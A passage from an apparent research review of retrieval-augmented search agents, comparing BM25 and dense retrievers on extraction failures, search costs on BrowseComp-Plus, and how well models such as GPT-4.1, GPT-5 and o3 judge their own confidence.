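"Extraction failure" is also a misleading name, because it suggests the model overlooked a fact in the passage. Mo and colleagues searched the whole collection for each missing fact on MuSiQue, and in 97.7% of cases they found no passage that stated it. Some gold passages may only imply the fact, and the judge was sometimes too strict. In 12 of its 16 disagreements with people, it rejected passages they considered sufficient.

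Mo and colleagues report that extraction failures make up 47% of all failed steps, but this share depends on how they count. The 47% comes from 1,749 extraction failures, counted by whether the gold passage was among all the passages retrieved so far. The comparison with Contriever uses a stricter count for each step, which gives 598 extraction failures for BM25, or about 18% of the 3,259 steps the judge considered unanswerable.

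Other studies find different proportions. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026), agents used BM25 to search their records of earlier conversations. They failed to find what they needed in 30% to 46% of cases and failed to use what they had found in only 4% to 6%.

Failures to use retrieved evidence were more common among the 176 BrowseComp-Plus questions that Li and colleagues' file-searching agent got right and their dense-retrieval agent got wrong. The dense-retrieval agent had found all the answer documents for 59 of these questions, some for 83 and none for 34. This sample probably overstates how often dense-retrieval agents fail this way, because it includes only questions that another agent answered correctly with the same language model.

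### What a missed passage costs

An agent can often recover from a failed search, but searching again costs money. Each search in the standard BrowseComp-Plus agent adds up to 2,560 tokens of text, and the language model usually has to process the whole conversation again before its next step. Over 22 searches, the model can process about 650,000 tokens of search results, counting repeats. Halving the number of searches to 11 cuts that to about 170,000, roughly a quarter as many. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, and Hsu and colleagues credit this for part of Pi-Serini's low cost.

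In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 made 6% fewer searches and cost 10% less with the dense retriever than with BM25. These savings are small compared with the 14-point difference in accuracy. GPT-5 found less of the evidence with BM25 despite searching more, so its ability to search again only partly made up for the weaker retriever.

The agent also has to recognise that something is missing. If it picks the wrong engineer for the Harlow bridge, it may answer without searching again. Chen and colleagues asked each agent how confident it was and compared this with how often it was right. GPT-4.1's confidence was off by 69 percentage points with BM25. Since it answered only 14.6% of the questions correctly, it must have been very confident in many wrong answers. The error fell to 55 points with the dense retriever. GPT-5 judged its answers much more accurately, with errors of 13.5 points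 with BM25 and 9.1 with the dense retriever. But o3's error was larger with the dense retriever, so finding more evidence doesn't always make an agent better at recognising when its answer is wrong.
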